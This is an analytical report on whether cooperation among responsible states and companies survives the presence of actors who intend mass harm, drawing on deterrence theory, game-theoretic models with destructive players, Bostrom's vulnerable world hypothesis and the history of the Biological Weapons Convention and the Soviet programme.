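# Can responsible actors keep cooperating when others intend mass harm?

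## The question and the kinds of actors involved

In an agreement to limit a dangerous technology, each party gives up something it could do on condition that the others give it up too, and each expects to end up safer or richer. Arms control treaties work this way, and so do many voluntary commitments among companies. Such an agreement gives no incentive to a person who wants nothing it offers. Researchers who study civil war, computer networks and biological weapons have each had to ask how that person affects cooperation among everyone else.

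Suppose two rival states and half a dozen biotechnology and AI companies agree not to try to make viruses more dangerous, to check who buys certain laboratory supplies, and to leave some findings unpublished. The states distrust each other and the companies compete for the same customers, but all of them prefer having the agreement to not having it. Meanwhile, a group of forty people wants to kill as many human beings as it can. It has not signed the agreement, and no terms would make it want to. A signatory may cheat, as with any treaty. Even if every signatory is honest, the agreement may do nothing to stop the group and may restrict those who could have stopped it.

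### Three kinds of actor

A *responsible actor* is a state, company or laboratory that wants to prevent mass harm, even if it competes with other responsible actors. A *defector* breaks or avoids an agreement for its own gain, but the right incentives could lead it to cooperate again. A *malicious actor* is a person, group or state for whom mass harm is the goal rather than a by-product of seeking advantage. This report classifies actors by their aims, regardless of how many people die, so a firm that skips safety checks to save money is a defector even if a pathogen escapes and kills thousands, and a man who plots to start an epidemic is malicious even if he fails.

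Computer scientists have distinguished nearly the same kinds of actors. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, designed a backup service in which people store copies of each other's files and no central authority controls the machines. Altruistic machines follow the rules even when deviating would benefit them. Rational machines deviate if and only if they benefit from it. Byzantine machines may deviate for any reason, including that someone values harming the system or its users. The designers give rational machines incentives to follow the rules. They also assume a limit on the number of Byzantine machines and build the service to survive them. These categories only partly fit human actors, since a Byzantine machine may just be broken, and a responsible actor is usually less selfless than an altruistic machine.

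For pandemics, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) sorts adversaries by motive in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. He distinguishes powerful nations, rogue states that want their own deterrent, extremists who want to coerce somebody, and zealots who want mass death. He considers both kinds of state open to deterrence, extremists "somewhat" open to it, and zealots not at all. He roughly estimates that there are fewer than 25 states in the first two groups and more than 1,000 people or groups in each of the other two, though he notes that most zealots could not do original research. Only the zealots are malicious actors in the strict sense, because an extremist who makes threats to win a concession still wants something that another party could grant or refuse.

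### Which tools work on whom

Incentives are rewards for keeping to an agreement, such as trade, shared technology, or simply the other side's restraint. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, while *deterrence by denial* discourages it by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. The Atlantic Council (2021) contrasts threatening to destroy an opponent's cities and industry with trying to convince him that he cannot win on the battlefield. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, illustrates denial with a parked car. Cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat make the car seem not worth stealing, so the thief tries an easier target.

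Physical prevention takes away the means of attack whatever the attacker believes, as when a seller refuses an order or the police make an arrest. Strategists often confuse it with deterrence by denial. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces the confusion to two separate traditions of thinking about denial, one concerned with coercion and the other with control. The distinction matters because a secret vaccine stockpile saves lives without deterring anyone. If a government advertises its stockpile, as the United States has done with its smallpox vaccine, the stockpile may deter attackers as well as save lives.

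| | Incentives | Deterrence by punishment | Deterrence by denial | Physical prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible actor | Help it bear the cost of restraint | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | Guards it against theft and accident |
| Defector | Work if they beat the gain from cheating | Works if cheating is likely to come to light | Works if cheating looks futile | Works, at some cost to honest users |
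| Malicious actor | No hold | Little or no hold | Works only if every route looks hopeless | Works wherever it reaches |

A little algebra explains the bottom row. An actor who weighs costs and benefits will attack when

pG − qL > R

where p is the chance of success as the actor sees it, G the value it places on success, q the chance that others identify and punish it, L what it would lose by the punishment, and R what it gets by holding back. Incentives raise R, threats raise q or L, and deterrence by denial lowers p. Now let the actor accept its own destruction. Prison and death stop counting as losses, so L drops to about zero. R drops too, since trade and security are worth nothing to someone who does not plan to be around to enjoy them. What remains is pG > 0, which holds for any chance of success above zero. Esvelt reaches the same place in words: the only way to deter zealots is to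 advertise, credibly, that every method open to them will fail.

Governments came to a similar view after the attacks of September 2001. The White House's *Strengthen Alliances to Defeat Global Terrorism and Work to Prevent Attacks*, which summarises the 2002 national security strategy, said the United States could "no longer simply rely on deterrence to keep the terrorists at bay". The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* highlighted the strategy's reason, which was that the enemy seeks "martyrdom in death".

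The algebra is too simple, though, because it leaves out the money and effort an attempt takes. A group with one skilled member and little money may drop a plan that looks nearly hopeless and turn to guns or explosives, which would be terrible but much less harmful than a pandemic. So denial can do some good even when it isn't certain to stop an attack. The algebra also treats the group as a single actor, when most groups depend on hosts, suppliers and half-committed followers who do have something to lose. Scholars have built on this, and NSI (2024) reviews four adapted models of deterring terrorists. They include triadic deterrence, which puts pressure on a state that shelters the group, and deterrence by delegitimization, which attacks the group's justification for violence. These models are useful additions, but they help least against a few people working alone.

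Telling a defector from a malicious actor is harder than defining them, and the best evidence on what happens when outsiders get it wrong comes from civil wars. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000) studied parties that use violence to wreck peace settlements, which he calls spoilers. Limited spoilers have a fixed grievance that a settlement might meet. Greedy spoilers demand more or less depending on what they stand to lose. Total spoilers want all the power and will not change their minds, so concessions only strengthen them. Seeking total power is different from seeking mass death, but the two pose much the same problem for a negotiator. In Mozambique, people called the rebel movement RENAMO the "Khmer Rouge of Africa", but it turned out to be a limited spoiler. The United Nations met its costly demands, and RENAMO lost an election and disarmed.

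In Rwanda, by contrast, the UN threatened in 1994 to withdraw its peacekeepers to press President Habyarimana into carrying out a peace accord. The threat did put pressure on him, but it also emboldened Hutu extremists outside the accord, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. The genocide that followed killed more than 800,000 people in under three months. For total spoilers, Stedman recommends either defeat by force or the "departing train", in which the peace goes ahead without them while its guardians protect those who signed and cut the spoilers off from money and weapons. This amounts to denial and prevention. A spoiler's type can change, since a new leader can turn a total spoiler into a limited one. E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* describes a rival school that looks to circumstances more than character to explain why spoilers appear.

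### Where a malicious actor can stand

Stedman also separates spoilers inside an agreement from those outside it, and the same distinction applies to actors who intend mass harm. A malicious actor on the inside signs the agreement and then violates it in secret, complying enough to look sincere while keeping what it needs for the attack. The remedy is *verification*, the means by which parties check that the others comply. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no verification system. Even a good inspector who finds a hidden laboratory may be unable to tell from the equipment whether its owner wants military advantage or mass death.

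A private group, like the forty people in the example, is outside the agreement. Treaties bind states, so the agreement affects such a group only through what governments and companies then do at home. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995, is the usual illustration, and Esvelt stresses that a trained virologist started its biological programme. Stedman's outside spoilers mostly use open violence, but a group planning to release a disease has every reason to hide its plans, as a signatory that cheats does.

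An insider intends harm but works for a responsible actor. Say she is a technician at one of the companies that signed. She has a badge, a clean record and a legitimate reason to handle dangerous material. A supplier that checks its customers will approve her orders, and an inspector will correctly find her employer in full compliance. Rewards and penalties aimed at the company do not apply to her. Within the company, vetting, limits on who can do what alone, and colleagues who notice might stop her.

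### Why pathogens are the standard example

Most writing on this problem eventually turns to disease, partly because pathogens multiply without further help from whoever released them. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, contrasts this with medical countermeasures, which often have to reach people one at a time. A small group could in principle do harm far out of proportion to its size.

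The same property makes pathogens a poor weapon for anyone seeking advantage. They spread slowly by military standards and do not distinguish friend from enemy. In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) write that the risk of a weapon rebounding on its user has for decades been the main practical restraint on use, and they worry that new techniques for controlling organisms will weaken it. Esvelt doubts that better targeting would make pandemic agents much more useful to powerful states. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists four brakes on harm: punishment, denial, norms and entanglement, which means that an attack also hurts the attacker. Entanglement applies to anyone who uses a pathogen, but it restrains only those who mind being hurt.

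Biology is also *dual use*, meaning that its knowledge, equipment and materials can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. Borkar and her co-authors observe that the tools used to defend against an engineered pathogen could also be used to make one. Participants at Livermore contrasted this with nuclear weapons, whose key materials are scarcer and easier to control centrally. Ordinary hospitals, universities and firms hold much of what a biological attacker would need, so banning it would harm medicine first.

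Finally, the source of an outbreak can be hard to identify. An attack may first appear as a cluster of unexplained illness, and officials may argue for months over whether it came from nature, an accident or an enemy. States can't punish an attacker they haven't identified, but *Beyond deterrence* argues that denial strategies in general don't require knowing who the attacker is. A malicious actor may even exploit the confusion. Esvelt warns that if states promised in advance to retaliate, an attacker could fake the evidence and set them against one another, and the promised retaliation would cause more deaths.

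Participants at Livermore argued that uncertain origin could also discourage most terrorist groups, because they want credit for dramatic attacks and an outbreak that nobody can trace brings none. They thought that only a few apocalyptic groups might want a weapon that caused such an outbreak, and that these groups were too small to develop one. This is informed opinion, and according to the same summary, the intentions of adversaries "remain poorly understood".

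### Four answers

People who accept most of this still disagree about what responsible actors should do.

Some argue that restraint only weakens responsible actors, because those who keep an agreement give up research, markets and perhaps the knowledge they need for defence, while a group that never signed loses nothing. Participants at Livermore raised a milder version of this argument, warning that heavy rules on American firms would drive talent and manufacturing abroad.

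Others think that a common danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Esvelt argues that powerful nations, and even rogue states, share a strategic interest in keeping others from obtaining pandemic agents. Some at Livermore said the same of the United States and China, despite their other differences.

A third camp believes that norms and treaties already provide most of the protection needed and that the threat is overstated. Its best evidence is the "near total absence" of biological attacks, for which Buchanan and colleagues find no good explanation, though they suggest the taboo may be stronger than people presume. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, take the danger seriously but partly agree with this camp. They think the lone attacker with a virus gets too much attention compared with states and organised groups, and they credit diplomacy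 with saving lives.

The remaining answer is that defences must come first, because no agreement covers everyone. Esvelt wants treaties and supply controls mainly to gain time until early detection and protective equipment can stop an outbreak, whoever started it.

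## What formal models say about cooperation with destructive players

History is a poor guide to whether a common danger makes rivals cooperate, because nobody can observe how the Allies would have treated each other without Hitler. Game theorists can study the question by specifying what each type of player gains and loses, adding some players who only destroy, and calculating what the others will do. In two such models, the destructive players sometimes make everyone else behave better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started with a different question, how many people could carry out an attack, and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion.

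### The joker model

The usual starting point is the public goods game. Each player in a group of n can pay 1 into a common pot. The game multiplies every payment by r, and all the players share the pot equally, whether they paid or not. With n = 5 and r = 3, if everyone pays, the pot holds 15 and each player receives 3, a gain of 2. If one player doesn't pay, the pot holds 12 and each share is 2.4, so the four who paid gain 1.4 and the one who didn't gains 2.4. A player gets back only 0.6 of their own payment, so they always do better by not paying. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays and nobody gains anything.

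Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, added a third type of player to the usual cooperators and defectors. A joker pays nothing, receives nothing, and does damage d, which falls equally on everyone in the group who is not a joker. In a group with m cooperators, j jokers and S = n − j other players, the payoffs are:

- defector: (rm − dj)/S
- cooperator: (rm − dj)/S − 1
- joker: 0

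Suppose d = 0.4 and a group has two cooperators, two defectors and one joker. The cooperators' contributions grow to 6, the joker destroys 0.4, and the other four players split the remaining 5.6, getting 1.4 each. The defectors keep 1.4, the cooperators are left with 0.4 after subtracting the 1 they each contributed, and the joker gets 0. Within any group, a defector ends up 1 ahead of a cooperator.

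Cooperators can still spread because of how the population changes over time. Players meet in many randomly formed groups and tend to copy whichever type earns more on average. Occasionally, a player switches type at random. The table shows what happens to a single newcomer in a large population made up entirely of another type, with the same values of n, r and d.

| Almost everyone is a | The newcomer is a | Newcomer's payoff | Everyone else's payoff |
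|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Defector | 2.4 | About 2 |
| Defector | Joker | 0 | Slightly below 0 |
| Joker | Cooperator | 0.4 | 0 |

Defectors replace cooperators because they share the benefits without contributing. But a population of defectors produces nothing, so any damage pushes its average payoff below zero. Jokers' payoff stays at zero, so players begin to copy them. Once nearly everyone is a joker, a lone cooperator keeps the full return of 3 on its contribution of 1. After losing 1.6 to the four jokers in its group, it is left with a net payoff of 0.4, while a lone defector would lose 1.6. Cooperators therefore replace the jokers, defectors replace the cooperators, and the cycle starts again.

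The cycle requires r > 1 + (n − 1)d, so a single cooperator must still have a net gain when all its partners are jokers. In the example, d has to be below 0.5. If d were 0.6, the lone cooperator would have a net loss of 0.4 and the population would stay all jokers. If d were zero, jokers would have no advantage over defectors and cooperation would die out as usual.

Arenas and his co-authors first worked this out mainly for very large populations. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) then simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 under three rules for copying. The cycle appeared under all three, as long as random switches were rare. Under the simplest rule, a player compares payoffs with one other player and copies that player if it earned more. With very rare switches, the population then spent a third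 of its time in each of three states: almost all cooperators, almost all defectors and almost all jokers. Under the second rule, copying became more likely as the gap in payoffs grew, and defectors lasted longer because jokers were slow to displace them. Under the third rule, which left the most to chance, cooperators held the population for almost half the time if payoffs only weakly influenced who got copied, and for about a quarter if the influence was stronger. When random switches were frequent, defectors usually dominated.

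Kouvaris, Requejo and colleagues (2018), in *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents*, linked 1,000 such populations in a ring. Cooperation sometimes emerged everywhere at once and sometimes only in patches, and a small change in the damage could abruptly switch the ring from one pattern to the other.

Cooperation for a third of the time is better than none, which is what the ordinary game produces, but for another third of the time almost everyone is a joker and nobody produces anything. A few jokers are also not enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A quick check using the payoff formulas in the paper by Kouvaris and his co-authors shows that, with n = 5 and r = 3, cooperators earn more on average than defectors only when jokers make up more than about 41% of the population. The "joker effect" therefore describes how cooperation recovers after destroyers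 have nearly taken over, and it offers little support for the idea that a handful of them would keep everyone else cooperating.

### Paying for protection

Unlike players in the joker model, those in the virus inoculation game can defend themselves, which makes the game a better match for the problem of mass harm. The original setting is a computer network, but the players could equally be people deciding whether to get vaccinated.

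Each of n players either pays C for protection or stays unprotected. A virus then starts at one player, picked at random, and spreads to every unprotected player it can reach through other unprotected players. Someone in an unprotected cluster of k players has a k/n chance of infection. Infection costs L, so the expected loss is L × k/n. As Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, a selfish player buys protection only if the cluster they would otherwise be in has more than Cn/L players.

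With n = 100, C = 1 and L = 10, that threshold is 10. A player in a cluster of 8 expects to lose 0.8 and does nothing, while a player in a cluster of 12 expects to lose 1.2 and gives up 1 to avoid that loss.

Selfish choices can waste a lot of protection. On a ten-by-ten grid, each of the hundred players touches the neighbours above, below and on either side. If everyone in every second column buys protection, fifty players pay 1 each. The other fifty are in five separate columns of ten and expect to lose 1 each, so the total cost is 100. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. An unprotected player would pay 1 to avoid an expected loss of 1, and a protected player who stopped paying would join a cluster of at least 11 and expect to lose more than 1.

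If the same fifty protected players are spread out like the black squares of a chessboard, every unprotected player is alone and expects to lose 0.1, so the total cost falls to 55. But this arrangement is unstable. A protected player in the middle who gave up protection would join four neighbours in a cluster of 5 and expect to lose only 0.5, half the cost of protection. The neighbours' risk would go up fivefold, but a selfish player ignores that. Economists and computer scientists call the ratio of the total cost in the worst stable outcome to the lowest possible total cost the *price of anarchy*.

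*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) adds players who want to make the total cost as high as possible and who falsely claim to be protected. In the column example, one such liar in a protected column connects two unprotected columns into a cluster of 21, and the twenty selfish players in it now expect to lose 2.1 each instead of 1. The total cost to the selfish players rises from 100 to 121. With four liars, one in each protected column between two unprotected ones, all five unprotected columns join into a cluster of 54, and the total rises to 316. Four players out of a hundred have tripled the total cost to the others without attacking anyone directly, by breaking barriers that the others relied on.

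The *price of malice* measures this damage. It is the cost of the worst stable outcome with a given number of malicious players, divided by the cost of the worst one with none (strictly, both are first compared with the best possible outcome). Moscibroda and his co-authors show that on a grid where nobody suspects anything, the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the number of liars. They also say that taxes or payments can help when the price of anarchy is high, because selfish players respond to them, but not when the price of malice is high. In that case, often the only remedy is to defend the system or keep the number of malicious players small.

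### When fear helps

So far the selfish players have trusted everyone's claims. Suppose instead they all know that two of the hundred players are lying, but not which two, and each prepares for the worst possible placement of the liars.

The columns are no longer stable. An unprotected player has to allow for two liars connecting three columns into a cluster of 32, with an expected loss of 3.2, so buying protection now makes sense. The chessboard, however, becomes stable. A protected player in the middle who gave up protection would have to allow for a cluster of 13 instead of 5. The expected loss would be 1.3, more than protection costs, so the player keeps it. A protected player in a corner exactly breaks even. An unprotected player faces a cluster of 9 at worst and has no reason to change. Wherever the liars actually are, the total cost to the others is below 59. The known presence of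 two malicious players can thus keep an arrangement stable that costs far less than the 100 that selfish players might settle for without them.

Moscibroda and his co-authors call the inverse of the price of malice the *fear factor*. A fear factor above 1 means that fear has done more good than the attackers have done harm. Their general theorem for fearful players only sets a lower limit on the price of malice. Because that limit is below 1, the theorem allows for an improvement but doesn't guarantee one, and other stable arrangements may be worse than the chessboard. Too much fear can also remove the benefit. If the players know of ten liars, all ninety others buy protection and pay 1 each, which is what each player paid or expected to lose in the original columns.

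The benefit also depends on the game. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) models players who choose between shared resources that slow down with use, such as roads or network links. Each player has some chance of being malicious and wanting only to delay the others. Gairing found that the chance of malicious players can reduce the average delay in the worst stable outcome of certain games. But Meier and colleagues mention a later study that found no such benefit when players build links in a network.

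The standard game also assumes that players see the whole network and work out their best response. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) instead models players who play repeatedly, see only their neighbours' results and imitate whoever is doing well. Even without malicious players, the outcome could be much worse than the standard analysis predicts, and the population did not always spend most of its time in the stable arrangements. This is a problem for the fear factor, because the chessboard holds only if players correctly predict clusters they have never seen.

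*Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) studies networks with hidden malicious members and shows that a central planner who designs the connections well can completely remove the waste caused by leaving each member to arrange its own defence. For laboratories or companies, the equivalent would be a planner who decides who shares materials and access with whom, and who assumes from the start that a few members are malicious.

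Choosing partners raises the same difficulty. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, illustrate it with four boxes labelled as worth 8, 7, 5 and 4. An opponent has emptied one of them, so a player who always takes the box marked 8 may get nothing. The best strategy is to pick at random among the first three, with chances of about 27%, 31% and 43%, which guarantees an average of at least about 4.27 whichever box is empty. The box marked 8 gets the lowest chance of the three because the player would lose the most if it were empty. The same method works for choosing a team when some candidates are impostors. If there are at least as many impostors as places, any predictable choice could produce a team of only impostors.

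### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In both games, the number of destroyers is set from outside or changes through imitation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what happens when technology lets many more people become destroyers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back, because people can't un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

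Bostrom's main example is an imagined history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. If Szilard had kept the secret, other physicists would have found it. If a government had closed physics departments, people would have wondered why, and the materials were too common to confiscate. Many cities would have been destroyed, some by people who just wanted to see what would happen.

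The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups on their own territory from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual", and they are malicious actors in the sense used here. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

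A short formula shows why the number of capable people matters so much. If N people are able to carry out an attack, and each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person who can use a destructive technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it for mass harm. If 30,000 people can use it, the chance of at least one attack is about 3% a year. If the technology becomes easier to use and 3 million people can use it, the chance rises to about 95% without anyone becoming more violent. Even at 3% a year, the chance of at least one attack passes 50% after about 23 years.

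The inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured p, and people with the relevant training may be more or less dangerous than average. Attacks may also inspire copies, which breaks the assumption of independence. Most importantly, the formula counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a successful attack with 3 million capable people would drop from 95% back to about 3%. When p is small, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of people who could attack, how likely each is to try, and how likely an attempt is to work, so a hundredfold reduction in any of them has the same effect.

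Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. For inventions that let individuals kill on a huge scale, he thinks this means monitoring everyone in the world in real time. In some scenarios, the monitoring system would have to be in place before the invention appeared.

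The obvious objection is abuse, since a government that can watch everyone can watch its opponents, and if a single authority governs the world there is no other country to escape to. Bostrom supposes that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept a large increase if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and that people who value national sovereignty might prefer world government to a nuclear holocaust. He deliberately defines devastation as something terrible enough to outweigh reasonable objections. His argument is persuasive on those terms, but it depends on knowing that the danger is real, which he says is an open question. If the system has to be in place before anyone knows, people would have to accept a definite loss of freedom to avoid a danger that might never arrive. Some readers in an online discussion of the paper worried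 instead that his vivid picture of a "high-tech panopticon" would catch on for its own sake.

Surveillance would also make mistakes. Suppose a system watches the 3 million capable people, of whom three attempt an attack in an average year. If it catches 99% of attackers in time and wrongly accuses 1% of the innocent, it will accuse about 30,000 innocent people that year, or roughly 10,000 for every real attacker. The chance that an attacker gets through will still be about 3% a year. Heavy-handed policing could even raise p by turning some of the wrongly accused against society. A more accurate system would do better, but no one has judged human intentions with anything close to the accuracy needed.

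It is also doubtful that such a system could ever exist. States that won't let foreign inspectors into their laboratories are unlikely to let foreign officials watch their citizens, and a single refusal would leave a gap in the defence. Bostrom's partial answer is that narrower measures would protect against some black balls. His examples include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biology, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy a machine for it. These measures would mostly reduce the number of people able to attack. In the formula, cutting that number from 3 million to 30,000 has the same effect as a surveillance system that catches 99% of attackers, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. Bostrom also says that his argument doesn't settle whether mass surveillance or world government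 would be desirable overall, because other considerations matter too.

### How far the models apply

The joker model fits the real problem worst. Its cycle depends on players copying jokers because jokers do better than defectors, but people who commit mass murder aren't doing it because they gain slightly more than they would by breaking a treaty. Without that copying, jokers never take over and cooperators never get the chance to return. Arenas and colleagues give the wartime alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against Hitler as an example, but its leaders recognised a threat and planned for it. The alliance is therefore evidence for the common-enemy argument, but the model isn't, because its players have no memory or foresight.

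The joker game also models damage unrealistically, because every loss is limited and the next round begins as if nothing had happened. This is why a ruined population can recover as soon as one cooperator appears. People killed in a severe pandemic could not return for another round, and the survivors would have one experience to learn from instead of thousands. The model comes closest to irreversible harm when d is too high for a lone cooperator to survive. The jokers then win permanently, and destruction no longer helps cooperation.

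The inoculation game holds up better, because its players respond to a threat they know about and nobody has to copy the attackers. But its frightened players can only buy protection, which always helps their neighbours, while a frightened government can also hoard medicines, close its laboratories to foreigners or start a weapons programme of its own. Because biology is dual use, rivals may also mistake defensive work for a weapons programme. Fear encourages cooperation only when the easiest way to feel safer also makes others safer, and that depends on what governments have agreed in advance.

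Selfish people may not respond to incentives as the models assume, either. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of game theory and computer security, describe a nursery that started fining parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and this continued after the nursery dropped the fine. Azouvi and Hicks also point out that security engineers usually don't ask how much an attacker values success, because a good defence should work against any attacker. That rule makes sense when nobody knows whether the other side wants money, power or mass death.

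One result from the grid does not depend on any of these doubtful assumptions. With two hidden liars in the worst places among the protected columns, the selfish players' total cost is 164, compared with at most 59 when the two liars are among the protected players on the chessboard. The attackers are equally malicious in both cases and the same number of players have paid for protection, so the difference comes entirely from how well the others have coordinated. An agreement can therefore limit the damage malicious actors do, even though it gives them no reason to stop, provided that its members check one another's claims to be protected.

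Bostrom is right that as more people gain the ability to cause mass harm, a tiny proportion of malicious ones becomes a serious danger, and that good relations among everyone else don't change this. His remedy, universal surveillance, follows less directly. It is meant to reduce the chance that a willing attacker gets as far as an attempt, which is harder to control than who has access to the means or how likely an attempt is to succeed. Responsible actors can also restrict access and make attempts more likely to fail.

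## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The 189 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised never to make biological weapons, but they have no agreed way to check whether other members are keeping that promise. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who joins. It then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for almost twenty years. Early in that period, it was also supplying vaccine for the global campaign to eradicate smallpox.

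The Soviet state was a defector by the definitions used here. It wanted a military advantage over its rivals and had a great deal to lose. Pressure and a change of leaders eventually led it to admit what it had done. The treaty failed to restrain a superpower, which raises doubts about whether it would be any use against anyone worse. Most other states did stay away from biological weapons, but people still disagree about whether the treaty is the reason.

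### What the treaty forbids and permits

The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war but let countries keep stocks.

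Article I bans germs according to their intended use and does not list specific ones. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The drafters chose this wording so that the ban would cover organisms nobody had yet discovered or made, and it has done so. But it also means that finding a dangerous microbe in a laboratory's freezer does little by itself to prove a violation.

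| Article | What members agree to do | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| I | Never make or keep biological weapons | Purpose decides what is legal, and purpose is hard to see |
| III | Help nobody else to get them | Each exporter judges for itself which sales are too risky |
| IV | Ban and prevent them everywhere on their own territory | Some members have no such law, or do not enforce it |
| V and VI | Consult about suspicions and take complaints to the UN Security Council | Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation |
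| VII | Help a member that a violation has put in danger | The Security Council has to find that there is a danger |
| X | Share biology for peaceful purposes | Members disagree about whether this limits sanctions and export bans |

Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings in Geneva since 2006, explains in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) that these duties extend beyond governments. Article III covers help to any recipient, and Article IV covers activity inside a member's borders, including in private companies. On paper, the treaty therefore covers a group like the forty people in the earlier example, because it requires every member to stop them.

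The convention has nobody to make sure that members comply. The treaty banning chemical weapons has a standing organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors, and its conference brings together 193 states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The biological treaty has only a small support office in Geneva. Guthrie's figures imply a budget of about two million dollars a year for the whole convention. Members are supposed to send in annual reports on their laboratories and defence research, but many don't, and nobody verifies those that arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the arrangement "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

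The convention's complaints procedure offers little help to a member that suspects a violation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, and members held a formal consultation under Article V. According to the American account in Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, Russian diplomats were circulating their conclusions before the other side had begun its presentations. Russia then went to the Security Council, where only China voted with it. Few governments believed the accusation, but the convention had no inspectorate whose report could have settled the matter.

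### The secret programme

The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and, within about two years, set up Biopreparat. It looked like a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, and parts of it did make them, but its main job was to develop weapons for the Ministry of Defence, which also had its own laboratories. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. That estimate is based largely on his memory, though other former staff also describe tens of thousands of workers at dozens of sites. The programme prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in war.

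Many people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans had a secret weapons programme too. Alibek said he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. A treaty with working inspections might have corrected that belief fifteen years earlier. Inspections might also have made no difference, because a government that wants a weapon can usually find a reason to distrust the evidence.

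In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and confiscated hospital records. The United States challenged this account in 1980, but Soviet officials maintained it, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to scientific audiences in America. Several respected American scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned for years against biological weapons.

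Meselson himself later disproved the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. After the Soviet Union fell, he took a team to the city. The team never entered the military site's laboratory, but it was free to walk round the city, talk to families and read gravestones. It worked out where the victims had been in the daytime in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the site, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the security police showed that victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team published its conclusion in 1994.

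The Sverdlovsk accident exposed the programme to anyone willing to look at the evidence, but the Soviet Union went almost unpunished. No government brought a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the programme kept growing. In the first section's formula, q is the chance that a cheat is caught and punished, and L is the loss the punishment causes. Discussions of verification are nearly always about q. After the accident, American intelligence was fairly sure what had happened, but L was close to zero.

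People who left the programme finally exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organisation. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, and in January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, acknowledged that the programme had existed, ordered it to stop, and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Alibek emigrated to the United States the same year.

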